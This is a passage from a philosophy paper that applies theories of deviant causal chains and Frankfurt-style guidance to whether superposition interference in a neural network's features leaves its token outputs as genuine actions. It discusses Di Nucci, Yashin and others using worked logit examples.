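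This leaves open whether the output was under control. Di Nucci describes a gunman, Ian, who fires at Jen. Halfway there, an invisible superhero grabs the bullet and steers it to the exact spot Ian aimed at. Di Nucci says that Ian did not kill Jen, because he did not control the shot. In a second version, the shot is accurate and the superhero only stands by. Di Nucci suggests that Ian and the superhero may then both have guidance and both kill intentionally.

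Interference that adds to a sufficient trained route lies between these versions. It contributes 0.5 to the total, but the trained route would have produced A without it. A is better judged not deviant here, because a route that responds to the evidence was working and was enough. The model still has less control than it appears to have, since the overlap would have produced A even if the evidence had been missing. The case where both routes are needed has no clear verdict. The evidence there was weak, and A would have been 0.1 behind without the overlap.

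If the model samples its output, we can say precisely what changes the outcome by holding the random draw fixed. Suppose the model draws a number between 0 and 1 and outputs A if the number is below A's probability, which interference raises from 0.43 to 0.55. Interference then changes the output from B to A only on draws between 0.43 and 0.55. On lower draws, the model would have output A anyway. So interference that both carries a goal to its own target and determines the outcome need not be common, even though interference is nearly everywhere.

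### Noise and close choices

An objector could say that when interference tips a model between two tokens, it does no more than random neural activity does when it tips a person between two options. Suppose a diner finds the soup and the salad equally appealing, and random activity in her neurons tips the balance towards the soup. She has still chosen the soup, and ordering it is still something she does.

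Brand, as retold by Yashin, considered a more extreme use of chance. Richard can no longer clap unaided because of an injury. An implanted device carries signals from his brain to his muscles, but a randomizer in it sometimes stops them. Brand cautiously concludes that when Richard does clap, the clap is his action. Whether he succeeds depends partly on chance, but the signal to clap comes from him.

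The diner's choice counts as hers because she had already weighed the options. Interference can be equally harmless. Suppose the model is writing the request in the letter, where "refund" and "reimbursement" would both do. The trained route adds 2 to each word's score, "refund" is 0.3 behind for reasons of style, and the overlap adds 0.5 to "refund". The output changes, but the request is just as good. Now suppose that "refund" is also 0.3 behind the next word of the address. The trained route adds nothing to "refund" there, because no request is being made. The overlap puts "refund" into the address even though nothing in the trained computation favoured it.

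But the difference between tipping a choice and bypassing the weighing is less sharp in a network than in a person. The climber's nerves open his hand whatever he has decided. An overlap adds to the same total as everything else. In the address, it puts "refund" only 0.2 ahead, so any consideration worth more than 0.2 against the word would still keep it out. The interference is therefore part of the final weighing, although it doesn't correspond to any reason.

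The comparison with noise is also flawed because the push has a different source. Random activity in the diner's neurons is not caused by her wanting soup, so it is closer to interference from unrelated features. A goal feature's overlap with a token would favour that same token in all of ten close choices, whereas noise would favour each side about five times. The overlap is more like a bias, such as a habit of ordering the first dish on the menu. People with such habits still choose their meals, provided they would have been content with the alternatives.

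Keshet would not call the model's output a choice in either case, because he holds that randomness adds indeterminacy, not authorship. That principle also weakens the objection. If chance can't turn an event into an action, ordering the soup is an action because of the weighing that came before it. The objection therefore works only where the trained computation has rated both tokens acceptable.

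### A disturbance from inside the system

Interference arises within the network itself. Olah and colleagues accept that interference weights are real connections, though they say that the model doesn't "want to have them". They also point out that if a network stores two features in opposite directions along one dimension and has to double each of them, a single weight can double both. In such a network, it can seem arbitrary to call one part of the computation a disturbance of another.

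But the climber's nervousness is also internal to him, so being internal cannot rule out deviance. Yashin raises the same question about machines with his example of brain–computer interfaces. A user moves an image into a folder by looking at it and selecting it with a change in brain activity. A different change would delete the image. Yashin assumes the technology is good enough for the user to do this at will, without first performing a separate mental act. He describes three ways the selection could succeed.

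In the first case, the interface is about to miss the user's intention, but the user happens to blink. The blink distorts the recording of brain activity in a way that makes the interface recognize the intention. If the user had not intended to select the image, the blink would not have selected it. Yashin calls this deviant because blinking is not how the interface is meant to work. One might reply that the blink is only a background condition, like good lighting. Yashin answers that if the intention had caused the blink, the case would be an ordinary deviant chain, and it is hard to see why an accidental blink would give the user more control.

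In the second case, which involves no blink, the classifier makes an error that should have stopped it from recognizing the intention, but another computational error overrides the first, and the image is selected correctly. Yashin counts this as deviant too, although both errors occur inside the machine.

In the third case, the interface works perfectly, but its designer has attached a module that sometimes swaps one command for the other. The user tries to select the image, and the module is triggered to change the command to deletion but malfunctions, so the right command goes through. Yashin says this is not deviant. The user acted through a working interface, and the only thing that failed was a device meant to spoil the result.

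The three systems are about equally effective, and the user could not tell them apart by using them. Yashin argues from this that deviance depends on the boundary of the system that enables the action. The second case is deviant because the errors occur inside that boundary, whereas the faulty module in the third case lies outside it. For ordinary movements, he takes the boundary to be the body, but he offers no general rule for finding it in a machine.

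This makes the objection a reason to treat interference as deviant. If interference belongs to the same system as everything else, it resembles the errors in the second case, which Yashin counts as deviant. Someone could instead draw the boundary around the useful connections and treat all interference as an outside module. This makes little difference when interference determines the output, because the module has then switched B to A, and Yashin says that the user does not act when the module switches the command. A is therefore not an ordinary action on either boundary.

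The boundary does matter when two disturbances cancel. Suppose the goal and the evidence are both present, so the trained route adds 2 to A and would put it 1.7 ahead. An unrelated feature's interference subtracts 2, leaving A 0.3 behind, and the goal feature's own overlap adds 0.5, putting A 0.2 ahead. If the interference is inside the boundary, A is deviant because one error has overridden another, as in Yashin's second case. If all of it is outside, A is an ordinary output because the trained route produced it and an outside disturbance failed to change the result, as in his third case.

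It is hard to find a fact about the network that settles which boundary is right. Yashin's module is a separate part, and disabling it leaves a better interface. Researchers can detach a single connection of the one-layer transformer only in its expanded version. If the boundary depended on what could be detached, A might be deviant in the transformer but ordinary in its expanded copy, which is hard to accept because every logit is the same. The boundary would have to depend on something else, such as which connections training kept because they were useful, and function accounts already appeal to that.

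An anonymous reviewer of Yashin's earlier draft, whose report the journal published, found the point about boundaries underwhelming, since deviance always depends on how the behaviour comes about. The reviewer also objected to the emphasis on reliability, because the climber's horror might make him drop his companion every time and he would still not be doing it in the right way. Yashin revised his treatment of the cases but kept his preference for reliability accounts. The reviewer's example is especially relevant to interference, because a fixed overlap is as regular as any trained connection, and the example suggests that such regularity does not rule out deviance.

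### Control without the causal theory

All of this assumes that the causal theory of action is worth repairing, which Di Nucci denies. In his view, the cases of the climber and the pigs seem puzzling only because control is missing. He grants that this intuition alone does not refute the causal theory, since a causal theorist might explain control in causal terms, so he tries to show that such explanations fail.

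One such attempt requires the result to match the agent's plan, which excludes the pigs. But Di Nucci can rebuild the example even if the plan is for the bullet to hit the victim in the chest. The bullet hits the chest, a protective vest stops it, and the victim falls onto a knife. If the plan is made more detailed, the example can be rebuilt with another accident. A more detailed goal feature would have the same problem. If it represented "refund, written in the request", an overlap could still produce the word in the request by accident.

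Schlosser proposes that the climber's nervousness has no content, so his intention does not cause the movement in virtue of its content. Di Nucci replies that the intention's content matters at every step. Intending to drop someone is likely to make a decent person nervous, while intending to have a drink after the climb is not. He concludes that the climber's hand does not open by coincidence.

Random interference fits the causal theorist's diagnosis better than the climber example does. The goal's content affects which token the interference boosts, but when feature directions are random, the match between that content and the token is a coincidence. If correlations in the training data produced the overlap between directions, the case is closer to Di Nucci's description of the climber.

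Di Nucci replaces the causal condition with Frankfurt's notion of guidance, which doesn't require the agent to do anything at the time. Frankfurt's example is a driver whose car coasts downhill under gravity. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and never touches the controls. The car still moves under the driver's guidance because the driver is ready and able to intervene.

Mele objects that the driver must want or intend the car to coast, so guidance depends on mental causes after all. Di Nucci replies that Mele shows only that the driver might have such an intention. The driver may intend only to get home, and may leave the car alone because coasting does not get in the way.

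On this view, an output could come entirely from interference and still be guided. Suppose that the overlap adds 0.5 and puts "refund" 0.2 ahead at a point where the word does no harm. Suppose also that a later feature would subtract 1 from the word's logit if the word would harm the claim. That feature stays inactive here, like a driver who coasts downhill without touching the wheel but would steer if necessary. By Frankfurt's standard, the word is guided even though interference produced it. In the original two-output example, the output was not guided because nothing would have stopped A where it would do harm.

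A researcher who accepted Di Nucci's view would therefore spend less effort tracing the route and more changing the circumstances to see whether the model corrects itself. The measurements of overlaps and their effects would still be valid, but the label "deviant causal chain" would be unnecessary.

Di Nucci's view also seems to avoid the worry about intentions, since it doesn't require a mental state with the right content to cause each action. But Frankfurt distinguishes behaviour that the agent guides from behaviour guided by some mechanism that can't be identified with the agent. A later feature that suppresses "refund" is a mechanism, but whether its corrections count as the model's own guidance depends on whether the model is an agent, and sceptics such as Keshet would say it is not.
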